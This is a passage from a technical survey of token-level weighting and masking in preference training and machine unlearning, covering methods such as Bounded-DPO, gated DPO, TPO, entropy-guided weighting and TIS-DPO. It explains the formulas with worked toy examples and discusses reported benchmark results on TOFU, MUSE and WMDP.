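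This protection is limited, because a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can still offset a fall in the preferred response's. Suppose the preferred response's log probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 10. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, the loss is 0.80, higher than the 0.69 at the start. If the rejected response's log probability falls by 30 instead, the loss is only 0.15, even though the preferred response's is still down by 2.

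Cho and colleagues address this in Bounded-DPO by replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half of the reference probability. Even reducing the rejected response's probability to zero therefore widens the gap in the loss by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and any further improvement must come from raising the preferred response's probability. For a single pair, the preferred response provably keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

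The table shows their results on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single run. The tests also don't show how much limiting the penalty reduces safety. Once an unsafe answer has become several times less likely, Bounded-DPO does little to reduce its likelihood further. That reduction may not be enough if the model originally gave the answer often.

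### Damping the penalty on unlikely responses

NPO weakens the penalty according to how far a response has fallen. Some newer methods for preference training look at how unlikely the rejected response is now, since penalizing very unlikely text causes the most squeezing. They put a weight $w$ on the rejected response inside the DPO loss:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(y_w)-w\,g(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

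*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* multiplies the penalty on a rejected response by a "cooling weight", which approaches zero when the response's average log probability per token is far below a chosen level. Before the penalty is introduced, the model trains on good captions under a constraint that discourages overconfidence. On the COCO image-captioning test, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 with the full method and 136.9 with ordinary DPO.

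The first stage, which comes before preference training, apparently mattered more than the adaptive cooling weight. In the paper's ablations, skipping that stage lowered the score to 137.6, while replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered it only to 141.5. The paper nevertheless credits the cooling weight for most of the improvement.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use the geometric mean $s$ of the rejected response's token probabilities and set

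$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

A rejected response with a mean token probability of 0.20 receives almost the full penalty. At 0.10 the penalty's weight is 0.5, at 0.05 it is about 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version uses the token probability at the tenth percentile instead of the mean, so a few very unlikely tokens can reduce the penalty. With its default settings, the weight cannot drop below 0.44. Both versions still apply one weight to the whole response.

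In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a dataset of human preferences and measured changes in log probability. The comparison includes two methods that limit the penalty in other ways. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each response.

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
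| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, first version | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Gating almost eliminated the damage to unrelated responses. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so a fixed target may provide much of the benefit. The gate also slows the growth of the gap in the loss, so the reward for the preferred response lasts longer. Preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

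The gate also weakens the separation between preferred and rejected responses. In the experiment above, the gap between them grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5. In a few LLaMA-7B runs, the rejected responses became slightly more probable than before preference training. Mouiche and Bahi suggest that the reward for the preferred response raised their probability, because the gate had removed most of the penalty that would have lowered it. In safety training, the same effect could make an unsafe answer more likely. The gate also depends on the answer's probability given the training prompt, which may be low even if a jailbreak would still elicit the answer.

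Gated models beat their ungated counterparts between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work.

*Suan* (2026) provides more direct evidence on that trade-off. In its tests, IPO kept over-refusal low and answers helpful but improved safety only slightly. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety training, produced some of the most harmless models, but these models over-refused more and gave poorer answers. Both methods also greatly reduced the probability of the preferred responses. The paper's own method, which limits drift from the reference model, achieved the best balance. These results suggest that limiting the penalty can make a model somewhat less safe, but the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

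## Unlearning only the tokens that carry the unwanted content

A fading penalty and a retain loss both limit the damage to benign tokens, but neither separates those tokens from the unwanted ones. In unlearning, a trainer can separate them directly with a token mask or token weights. This depends on the unwanted content being in particular tokens and on the trainer finding them.

### The birthplace example with and without a mask

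Suppose we train a model to forget the answer "The author was born in Kuwait City", and it assigns somewhat lower probabilities to the wording than in the earlier example. The probabilities below are also invented, and the push under gradient ascent is again $1-p$.

| Token | Probability | Push without a mask | Push with a mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| author | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
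| was | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| born | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| City | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without a mask, the five benign tokens receive 0.85 of a total push of 1.45, or about 59%. "Author" receives almost as much as "Kuwait". As training drives all seven probabilities toward zero, each push approaches 1 and the benign share approaches 5/7, or 71%.

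A mask multiplies each token's term in the loss by a number $m_t$:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\Big[\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for "Kuwait" and "City" and 0 for the rest. Token weights work the same way but can also take values between 0 and 1. The exempt words stay in the model's context, so the penalty on "Kuwait" applies to its probability after "The author was born in".

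The mask stops the loss from directly lowering the probability of the benign words, but their probability can still fall because they share parameters with the penalized tokens. The mask also doesn't protect "Kuwait City" in other texts, such as an answer about the capital of Kuwait, so the retain set has to cover those. Even the penalty on "City" is questionable, since the word is highly predictable once the model has written "Kuwait".

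### Separating unwanted words from general words

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of labeling the words in TOFU answers as unwanted or general. For the first method, they prompted GPT-4o to list only the words that directly answer the question, leaving out the author's name unless the question asks for it. In three trials on the smallest forget set, any two lists shared 87% to 91% of their combined words. For the second method, they hid one word at a time and had DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. They labeled the word general if the prediction was correct and unwanted if it was wrong. GPT-4o's labels gave a better balance between forgetting and utility.

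The table shows the effect of GPT-4o's labels when Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the authors. Model utility was 0.76 before unlearning.

| Method | Forget quality, no mask | Forget quality, mask | Utility, no mask | Utility, mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
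| TPO, described below | not tested | 0.96 | not tested | 0.67 |

The mask helped in most rows, but NPO with the mask still reduced the model's utility by almost three quarters. The results were worse on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the mask cut NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02. With a retain loss added, the mask raised forget quality but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44.

Zhou and colleagues found one reason for the remaining damage. During masked NPO, the general words in the forget answers became less probable although the loss did not penalize them. Their own method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), therefore trains the model to keep writing those words. It also replaces the NPO penalty with one on the logits of the unwanted tokens:

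$$L_{\text{logit}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\big)\bigg)\bigg]$$

where $z_i$ is the current logit of the $i$-th unwanted token, $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its logit under the reference model, and $n$ is the number of unwanted tokens in the answer. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one does not raise the logits of competing tokens, so it avoids the cause of squeezing. If nothing else changes, the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

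In theory, a model could satisfy the loss by lowering every logit equally, which would leave all probabilities unchanged. The TOFU results suggest this did not happen. They don't show how much each part of TPO contributed to its final score, although adding the training on general words to masked NPO clearly slowed the decline in utility.

TPO was less effective at removing knowledge learned from news articles. Zhou and colleagues tested it with DistilBERT's labels and a retain loss on the news part of MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text. The score for reciting the forgotten articles fell from 56.3 to 29.4, but the score for answering questions about them fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. A model retrained without the articles scored 31.7 on those questions. NPO with a retain loss lowered the question score to 45.0 and kept about as much knowledge of the retained articles as TPO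 did. TPO came closest to the retrained model, though, on a test of whether outsiders could tell that the articles had been in the training data.

### Comparing two assistant models

A trainer can also find unwanted tokens by comparing a model that has seen the forget set with one that has not. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train one assistant on all the data and another on the retain set alone. They select a token if the assistants' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

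$$\big|\,p_{\text{full}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-p_{\text{retain}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\big|>\gamma$$

Both assistants should assign a high probability to "was" after "The author", but only the first should assign one to "Kuwait" after "born in". The method then applies gradient ascent to each selected token and the two tokens on each side of it, to remove the whole phrase. If it selects "Kuwait", it also penalizes "born" and "in". Ordinary training on the retain set continues at the same time.

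Wan and colleagues built one pair of assistants by fine-tuning copies of Mistral-7B and another pair from n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences and take up about 20 megabytes each.

The fairest comparison is with gradient ascent plus the same retain training, because the method adds only token selection to it. The table shows how well each model answered questions about the MUSE news articles.

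| Method | Forgotten articles | Retained articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Selection by n-gram models | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Selection by language models | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Selection recovered very little of the lost knowledge. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, random guessing would score 0.25. The model scored 0.21 without selection and 0.26 with selection by n-gram models.

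The TOFU results look better. A score for preferring true answers about retained authors rose from 0.39 to 0.44 when n-grams were used to select tokens, and to 0.48 when language models were used. But selection may explain little of the rise to 0.48. In that run, Wan and colleagues compared an assistant trained on all the data with one trained on the forget set, and selected tokens whose probabilities differed by less than 0.9. Both assistants had seen the forget set, so this rule must have selected nearly every token.

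Selecting tokens also did not prevent gibberish. The model with n-gram selection answered questions about forgotten authors with a string of capital S's, while its answers about other authors stayed fluent.

### Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, avoid extra models by using the uncertainty of the model itself. Few words can follow "The author was born", but many places can follow "born in". Entropy measures this spread:

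$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy-guided token weighting (ETW) gives each token a weight in proportion to its entropy:

$$w_t=\frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_j H_j}$$

The weights in an answer of $n$ tokens add up to $n$, so the method redistributes the penalty rather than shrinking it. It recomputes the weights as the model changes during training.

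In the birthplace example, suppose the model splits the other half of the probability at "Kuwait" evenly among 50 other place names and has only one alternative at every other position. "Kuwait" then gets a weight of 3.7, "author" 0.9 and "born" 0.3. Multiplying each weight by $1-p$ gives the new push, and the five benign tokens' share of it drops from 59% to about 25%.

The method is weak on well-memorized facts, because a model predicts them with little uncertainty. If "Kuwait" had a probability of 0.99, its entropy could be lower than that of "author". This is a real problem in TOFU, where the fine-tuned models gave the informative tokens an average probability of about 0.96.

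Even so, Koh and colleagues found that entropy separated informative tokens from benign ones better than the model's confidence in the correct token did. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random informative token above a random benign one. The best confidence-based method scored 0.66, and entropy scored at least 0.06 higher. But the score depends on the labels. When a fine-tuned model labeled the tokens automatically, entropy's AUC fell to 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. Koh and colleagues considered those labels incomplete, though they also had to correct errors in the labels they preferred.

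The next table shows results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors. The noun mask uses a grammar parser to penalize only nouns. All methods include a retain loss, and the threshold for meaningful forgetting is again 0.05.

| Method | 1B model: forget quality | Utility lost | 3B model: forget quality | Utility lost | 7B model: forget quality | Utility lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
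| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 4.3% | <0.001 | 4.4% | <0.001 | 1.3% |
| Noun mask | 0.002 | 3.5% | <0.001 | 5.0% | <0.001 | 0.1% |
| NPO | 0.09 | 6.6% | 0.08 | 4.3% | 0.47 | 6.3% |
| Entropy weights | 0.32 | 3.5% | 0.47 | 3.7% | 0.01 | 1.8% |

On the two smaller models, entropy weights produced more forgetting than NPO and reduced utility less. On the 7-billion-parameter model, NPO passed the test for forgetting but entropy weights did not. The noun mask barely improved on gradient ascent, perhaps because it also penalizes nouns that repeat the question, such as "author".

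Entropy weights also lowered the probability of the informative tokens to about the level of a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. In the smallest model, their average probability fell from 0.96 to 0.415, the same as in the never-trained model. The softmax temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the entropy calculation, still needs some tuning because the best value varied with the size of the forget set.

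### Learning the weights during unlearning

*Learning What to Forget* uses the retain set to decide which tokens are unwanted. Making "was" improbable would spoil thousands of retained answers, but the model can stop writing "Kuwait" after this question with almost no damage to them. The paper calls this damage the token's retain conflict. Formally, it is the smallest combined amount by which a single parameter setting can miss the minimum retain loss and the minimum forget loss on that token.

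Computing the conflict separately for each token would mean a full optimization every time. The paper instead chooses the parameters and the mask together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big[R(\theta)+\sum_i z_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big]\qquad\text{with}\quad z_i\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_i z_i=\rho N$$

Here $R$ is the retain loss, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the forget set, and $\rho$ is the share of those tokens to penalize. Without a fixed share, the mask could include all tokens or none.

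*Learning What to Forget* proves that the best solution selects only unwanted tokens if two conditions hold. First, the model must be able to suppress all the unwanted tokens together with only a small increase in the retain loss, and suppressing even one benign token must increase it more. Second, the share $\rho$ must be no larger than the true share of unwanted tokens, which the trainer has to estimate.

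A small scorer computes each token's weight from its hidden embedding $h_t$ as $\sigma(\langle w,h_t\rangle)$, where $w$ is a single learned vector. Every token starts with a weight of one half. Training alternates between the model and the scorer, and the best setting used one scorer update for every five model updates. Training the scorer beforehand on the original model worked poorly, because that model predicts the memorized facts so well that the scorer gets little training signal.

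The learned weights reached an average AUC of 0.75 against labels that Zhou and colleagues released. Entropy and the noun mask reached 0.67 to 0.68, and the assistant-model comparisons reached 0.54 to 0.63.

Better weights were not enough. Most of the methods in the next table use gradient ascent, but the paper's own method bounds the loss by multiplying the log probability by a power of the probability, so that $p^\beta\log p$ cannot fall below $-1/(e\beta)$. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 10% of the TOFU authors, always with a retain loss. A judge model scored the answers, and the table shows how far the scores fell relative to the original model. Ideally, scores fall a lot for forgotten authors and little for retained ones.

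| Tokens penalized | Forget loss | Drop on forgotten authors | Drop on retained authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | gradient ascent | 37.8% | 13.0% |
| All | NPO | 56.0% | 1.4% |
| All | bounded | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Selected by language models | gradient ascent | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| Selected by n-gram models | gradient ascent | 55.4% | 15.8% |
| Entropy weights | gradient ascent | 48.7% | 9.3% |
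| Ground-truth labels | gradient ascent | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| Ground-truth labels | bounded | 90.2% | 3.9% |
| Learned weights | bounded | 84.4% | 6.3% |

Gradient ascent on only the unwanted tokens did worse than NPO on all tokens, even with ground-truth labels. Using the same labels with NPO, whose loss is bounded, raised the drop on forgotten authors from 50% to 90% and halved the damage to retained ones. It is therefore better to limit the penalty first and then add a mask.

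The learned weights did not help in every case. When the model had to forget only two authors, they produced a 41.7% drop on the forgotten authors, while DPO with replacement answers produced an 80.6% drop and did less damage. The scorer probably had too few examples to learn from. On an 8-billion-parameter model, learned weights produced a 95.2% drop. A method without token weights, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set, produced a smaller drop of 87.2% after careful tuning but did less damage to retained answers. Each result comes from a single run.

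### What a masked model still reveals

The judge's scores in the last table are based on the most revealing response to each question about a forgotten author, across several rewordings, each asked both alone and after some retained questions and answers. The original model scored 93 out of 100. The score was still 48 after unlearning with entropy weights and about 64 after selection by language models, so someone who asked in a different way could still get much of the content.

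Simpler tests can miss this. One measures how much of the original answer a model can reproduce word for word. With a mask on nouns, that score fell from 0.71 to 0.05, which looks like near-complete removal, but the score on reworded questions fell by only 41%.

Masking is probably not the main reason the content stays recoverable, since gradient ascent on every token left more of it recoverable than gradient ascent on only the tokens selected by ground-truth labels. Both methods lower the probability of one wording, and the model may still be able to produce the same fact in others. But masking does not itself protect against rewording, and incomplete removal could be harder to notice because a model trained with a mask answers fluently.

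Outsiders who can retrain the model may also be able to recover the unwanted content. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, present a method that penalizes only 20% of the tokens. They warn that traces of the unwanted content may survive in the model and that further training could bring it back, but they did not test this.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main drawback |
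| --- | --- | --- |
| Word labels | GPT-4o, or a small model such as DistilBERT | label errors; private text may go to an outside company |
| Two assistant models | two n-gram models or two fine-tuned language models | a threshold that varies with the data |
| Entropy weights | only the model's own predictions | can overlook facts the model knows well |
| Learned weights | a one-vector scorer and a retain set | weak on small forget sets |

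Labeling is quick at this scale. GPT-4o took several minutes on TOFU, and DistilBERT took a few hours on the much longer MUSE texts. GPT-4o could not process the MUSE books because a single sample exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens. Sending personal data to an outside model may also defeat the purpose of removing it.

Full-size assistants are hard to justify because one trained only on the retain set is already close to the model that unlearning is meant to produce. A trainer who is able to train one might simply use it instead. The n-gram models avoid this problem and worked about as well in Wan and colleagues' tests.

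### When ordinary words carry the harm

All these methods assume that the unwanted content is in identifiable tokens. This assumption fits names, dates and places, where one or two words carry the fact and the rest of the sentence could be about anybody, but it fits procedures much less well. Suppose a bakery wants a model to forget a secret recipe whose key step is "chill the dough, rest it twice, then bake it slowly". Only the combination and order of these words are secret. A mask that selects only rare words would miss the step, while one that selects "chill", "rest" and "bake" would penalize words that other recipes need. The same problem would arise with a dangerous procedure written in everyday language.

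The difficulty remains with retain conflict. Because it takes context into account, suppressing "twice" after this exact sentence might do little harm to performance on the retain set. But if that set contains similar recipes, suppressing many of the words will harm performance, and the clean separation the theorem requires will not hold. *Learning What to Forget* acknowledges that natural language may meet this requirement only approximately.

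Even TOFU has answers of this kind. One describes the advice an invented author would give to other writers, and the annotators marked "draw lessons from" and "own experiences" as informative. These are common phrases, and people could reasonably disagree about which to penalize.

Zhou and colleagues say their method may not suit knowledge spread over many words, and they give the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as an example. This benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test for hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Two later papers applied token selection to it anyway. Wu and Zhou score each token mainly by how much its probability changes when they hide the nouns in the text, and partly by its entropy, then penalize the highest-scoring 20%. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better.

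| Model | Method | Biology questions | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StableLM 3B | before unlearning | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| | gradient ascent | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| | NPO | 37.3% | 35.3% |
| | mask on named entities | 36.5% | 35.1% |
| | entropy weights | 36.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | before unlearning | 75.9% | 66.3% |
| | NPO | 42.6% | 57.1% |
| | NPO on the top 20% of tokens | 40.8% | 61.6% |

Token selection helped, but the gains in forgetting were small. Koh and colleagues chose settings for their StableLM experiments that made the methods comparable, so all the unlearned models lost about ten points on MMLU. A simple mask on named entities did as well as entropy weights on biology and slightly better on cybersecurity. The clearest benefit was in Wu and Zhou's test on Qwen, where selection preserved 4.5 points on MMLU.

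These tests also favor token selection, because the answer to a multiple-choice question often depends on a name or a technical term. They do not show whether the model can still write a procedure step by step. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their scores may be less precise where the text expresses knowledge without explicit nouns.

Stronger evidence that a broad subject can be partly identified by its tokens comes from a different kind of training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from their models' pretraining data. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, and did less harm to other abilities. But a model trained this way never learns from the filtered tokens, so the result does not establish that penalizing them later would remove what a model already knows.

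## Weighting tokens inside preference pairs

Unwanted tokens are harder to find in preference data than in unlearning data, because a forget set contains known facts to remove while a preference pair records only that one whole response is better than another. Several methods still try to weight tokens individually, so that DPO penalizes some words in the rejected response more than others.

### The weighted loss

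Let $g_t(y)$ be the change in the log probability of token $t$ since training began. The sum of these changes is the $g(y)$ in the DPO loss. Weighted DPO multiplies each one by its own weight:

$$L_{\text{weighted}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t a_t\,g_t(y_w)-\sum_t b_t\,g_t(y_l)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the weights of token $t$ in the preferred and rejected responses, respectively. Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting $b_t$ to 0 exempts that token in the rejected response from the penalty. The weights also affect when the penalty fades, because tokens with zero weight don't count toward the gap between the responses.

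Suppose the preferred response is "I cannot say where the author was born" and the rejected one is "Sorry, the author was born in Kuwait City". They differ from the first word, so DPO penalizes every word of the rejected response. Good weights would keep the penalty on "Kuwait City" and remove it from "Sorry", "author", "was", "born" and "in". The word "the" is harder to classify because it is ordinary grammar but also begins the answer.

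Weights can cause a problem when the preferred and rejected responses share an opening. If an opening word has a weight of 1 in the preferred response and 0.5 in the rejected one, the reward and the penalty no longer cancel, and the word gets a net reward unrelated to the preference. Setting both weights to zero avoids this. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks shared openings this way, although in ordinary DPO they cancel without a mask.

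The most direct way to set the weights is to label each part of the response. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels sentences to improve factual accuracy. It rewards only the correct sentences in the preferred response and does not penalize the correct sentences in the rejected one. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) objects that masking neglects the effect of context, since the masked text still precedes the text that the model trains on. In its experiments, the choice of context strongly affected the results.

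### Estimating weights from two models

Most preference datasets have no such labels. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights by comparing two models, one inclined toward good responses and one toward bad ones.

They start from the idea that each token has its own reward, so a preferred response can contain poor tokens and a rejected one good tokens. The more the rewards vary within a response, the weaker the guarantee that the preferred response has the higher average. In their ideal dataset, the next token after any given text would have the same expected reward. Real data do not have this property, so they use importance sampling, which reweights the available examples to imitate a different dataset. They show that the dataset closest to the real one must have the form

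$$D^*=\frac{D}{w_t},\qquad w_t=k\,e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward. The resulting loss uses $w_t$ as the token weight and adds a term for drift from the reference model. In theory $k$ and $\mu$ depend on the preceding text, but in practice Liu and colleagues hold them constant.

They estimate the reward from the two models' probabilities:

$$r_t=\text{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)$$

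The clamp function keeps the value between the two limits. With $k=1$, the weight is $e^{r_t}$ in preferred responses and $e^{-r_t}$ in rejected ones. A rejected token's weight can therefore range from 0.22 to 1.65. The table applies the formula to the rejected response above, using invented probabilities.

| Token | Good model | Bad model | Reward after clamping | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
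| Sorry | 0.60 | 0.15 | +1.39 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| author | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| born | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Kuwait | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| City | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |

"Sorry" loses most of its penalty because the good model favors it. But "author", "was", "born" and "in" keep the full penalty, since a neutral token has a weight of 1. These five tokens have 50% of the total weight, compared with 63% in ordinary DPO. TIS-DPO is therefore better at strengthening the penalty on harmful tokens than at sparing ordinary grammar.

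Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model two instructions, one to be harmless and one to be harmful. The second trains one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones. The third trains two copies with DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected responses for one of them.

The next table shows results for LLaMA2-7B on two preference datasets. A classifier judged whether answers to harmful requests were safe, and a reward model scored helpfulness on ordinary requests. KTO learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

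| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: safe | Helpfulness | Anthropic-HH: safe | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 74.4% | 7.9 | 56.7% | 8.4 |
| PPO | 78.7% | 8.1 | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| KTO | 79.8% | 8.0 | 57.2% | 8.3 |
| TIS-DPO, instructions | 75.9% | 8.0 | 55.9% | 8.0 |
| TIS-DPO, supervised models | 89.6% | 7.8 | 81.4% | 8.1 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO models | 96.7% | 8.0 | 92.6% | 9.2 |

The gains in safety are large, and helpfulness did not decline with the DPO-trained models. Extra computation does not explain the gains, because ordinary DPO reached only 79.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF when trained for three epochs to match the computation used. Multiplying all weights by 0.5 or 2 changed the safety score by at most 1.5 points, so the differences between tokens probably matter more than the overall strength of training. The method also tolerated mislabeled data better than ordinary DPO. When Liu and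 colleagues swapped the labels on 20% of the pairs, the safety score fell by 3.5 points with the DPO-trained models and by 9.2 points with ordinary DPO.

Some of the reported figures may be copying errors and need checking. On both datasets, the instruction-based version has exactly the same safety, harmfulness, helpfulness and dialogue scores as another method, TDPO. The two stronger versions also have the same Anthropic-HH safety scores for LLaMA2-7B as for Mistral-7B.

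The ablation with random weights is also less informative than it looks. Random weights cut the safety score to 21%, compared with 74.9% for equal weights, but Liu and colleagues drew them from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter were negative. A negative weight reverses the training signal and rewards a token in the rejected response. The comparison with equal weights is fairer, but it does not separate the effect of weighting rejected tokens from that of weighting preferred ones, whose weights can reach 4.48.

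### When the weights come from the same loss

The best version of TIS-DPO is partly circular, because it uses DPO to find the tokens that DPO should not penalize. Suppose ordinary DPO lowers the probability of "was" in the rejected answer from 0.95 to 0.80, while the swapped version raises it to 0.97. The reward estimate is $\log(0.80/0.97)$, or about −0.19, and the weight is 1.21. The damage from the first run therefore makes the second run penalize "was" more heavily.

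The method can still work because errors on individual pairs partly average out. Over thousands of pairs, "was" appears in both good and bad responses, while instructions for a crime appear mostly in bad ones. But a harmless feature that is more common in rejected responses, such as a writing style, would not average out.

Liu and colleagues found one systematic error of this kind. In long responses, the average weight rose with token position. They suspect that the DPO-trained models caused this. Multiplying the weight at position $N$ by $0.995^{N-1}$ raised the safety score from 96.7% to 97.9%.

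The other two versions are less circular, but they estimate the weights less well. Supervised training avoids a negative gradient, though it still learns from labels on whole responses. Separate instructions avoid the preference labels, but with the original data they barely improved on DPO. They worked better when the model wrote the training responses itself, raising the safety score from 49.8% to 68.3%. DPO-trained models still did best in that setting, with 81.3%.

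### Important tokens are not always harmful

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, need no second model. Their method, TI-DPO, passes a response through the model and takes the largest logit at the final position. It then computes how sensitive this logit is to the input vector $e_i$ of each token:

$$I_i=\Big\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\max_v z_v\Big\rVert_1$$

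This technique is called gradient attribution. Yang and colleagues want to find the tokens that affect human preference, but the formula measures which tokens influence the model's most confident next word at the end of the response. It contains no reward or preference label.

TI-DPO mixes these scores with a prior, a fixed pattern of weights that depends only on position. For a response of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, the combined weight is

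$$W_t=\lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_i I_i}+(1-\lambda)\,P_t,\qquad P_t=\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{t-(T-1)/2}{T/4}\right)^2\right)$$

The prior is highest in the middle because models tend to underuse the middle of a text. In "Sorry, the author was born in Kuwait City", it gives "was" and "born" 0.97, "Kuwait" 0.46 and "City" 0.22, so it would protect the place name better than the grammar. A refusal that begins "I cannot" has the same problem because its most important words come first.

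TI-DPO also has a triplet loss, which compares three responses. The model generates a new response that starts from the preferred one, and the loss penalizes it unless the new response is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one by a margin $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ \sum_t\big(g_t(y)-g_t(y_w)\big)^2-\sum_t\big(g_t(y)-g_t(y_l)\big)^2+\alpha\Big)\Big]$$

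Here $y$ is the new response. The distance compares changes in log probability at matching positions, but the tokens there may be unrelated, so it is only a rough measure of similarity.

Yang and colleagues publish the weights for one rejected answer to a question about a headache: "Don't worry, you can just take some painkillers casually, it should be fine". The words "painkillers", "casually" and "fine" have weights of 0.91 to 1.00, and the other ten have 0.21 or less. A person might choose similar weights, but one example can't show how often the method succeeds. The paper's proofs that TI-DPO beats DPO don't show this either, because they assume that unimportant tokens get low weights.

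Across six benchmarks and three base models, TI-DPO averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO, 61.1 for TIS-DPO and 62.1 for GRPO. In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, the reliability score was 86.8 with the full method, 83.0 without the triplet loss and 80.0 with uniform weights, so the token weights seem to help more than the triplet loss. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code, truthfulness and instruction following, but not refusing harmful requests.

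In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to judge which response in a preference pair is better, then weight each token by how much attention the model gives it when producing the verdict. Their method, AttentionPO, beat the preference method SimPO by up to 4 points on AlpacaEval. Words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False" received some of the highest weights.

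Attention and gradient attribution measure how important a token is, but not whether it is good or bad. A judge may attend closely to an excellent sentence in a rejected answer, and weighted DPO would then penalize that sentence most.

### Protecting tokens that support the preferred response

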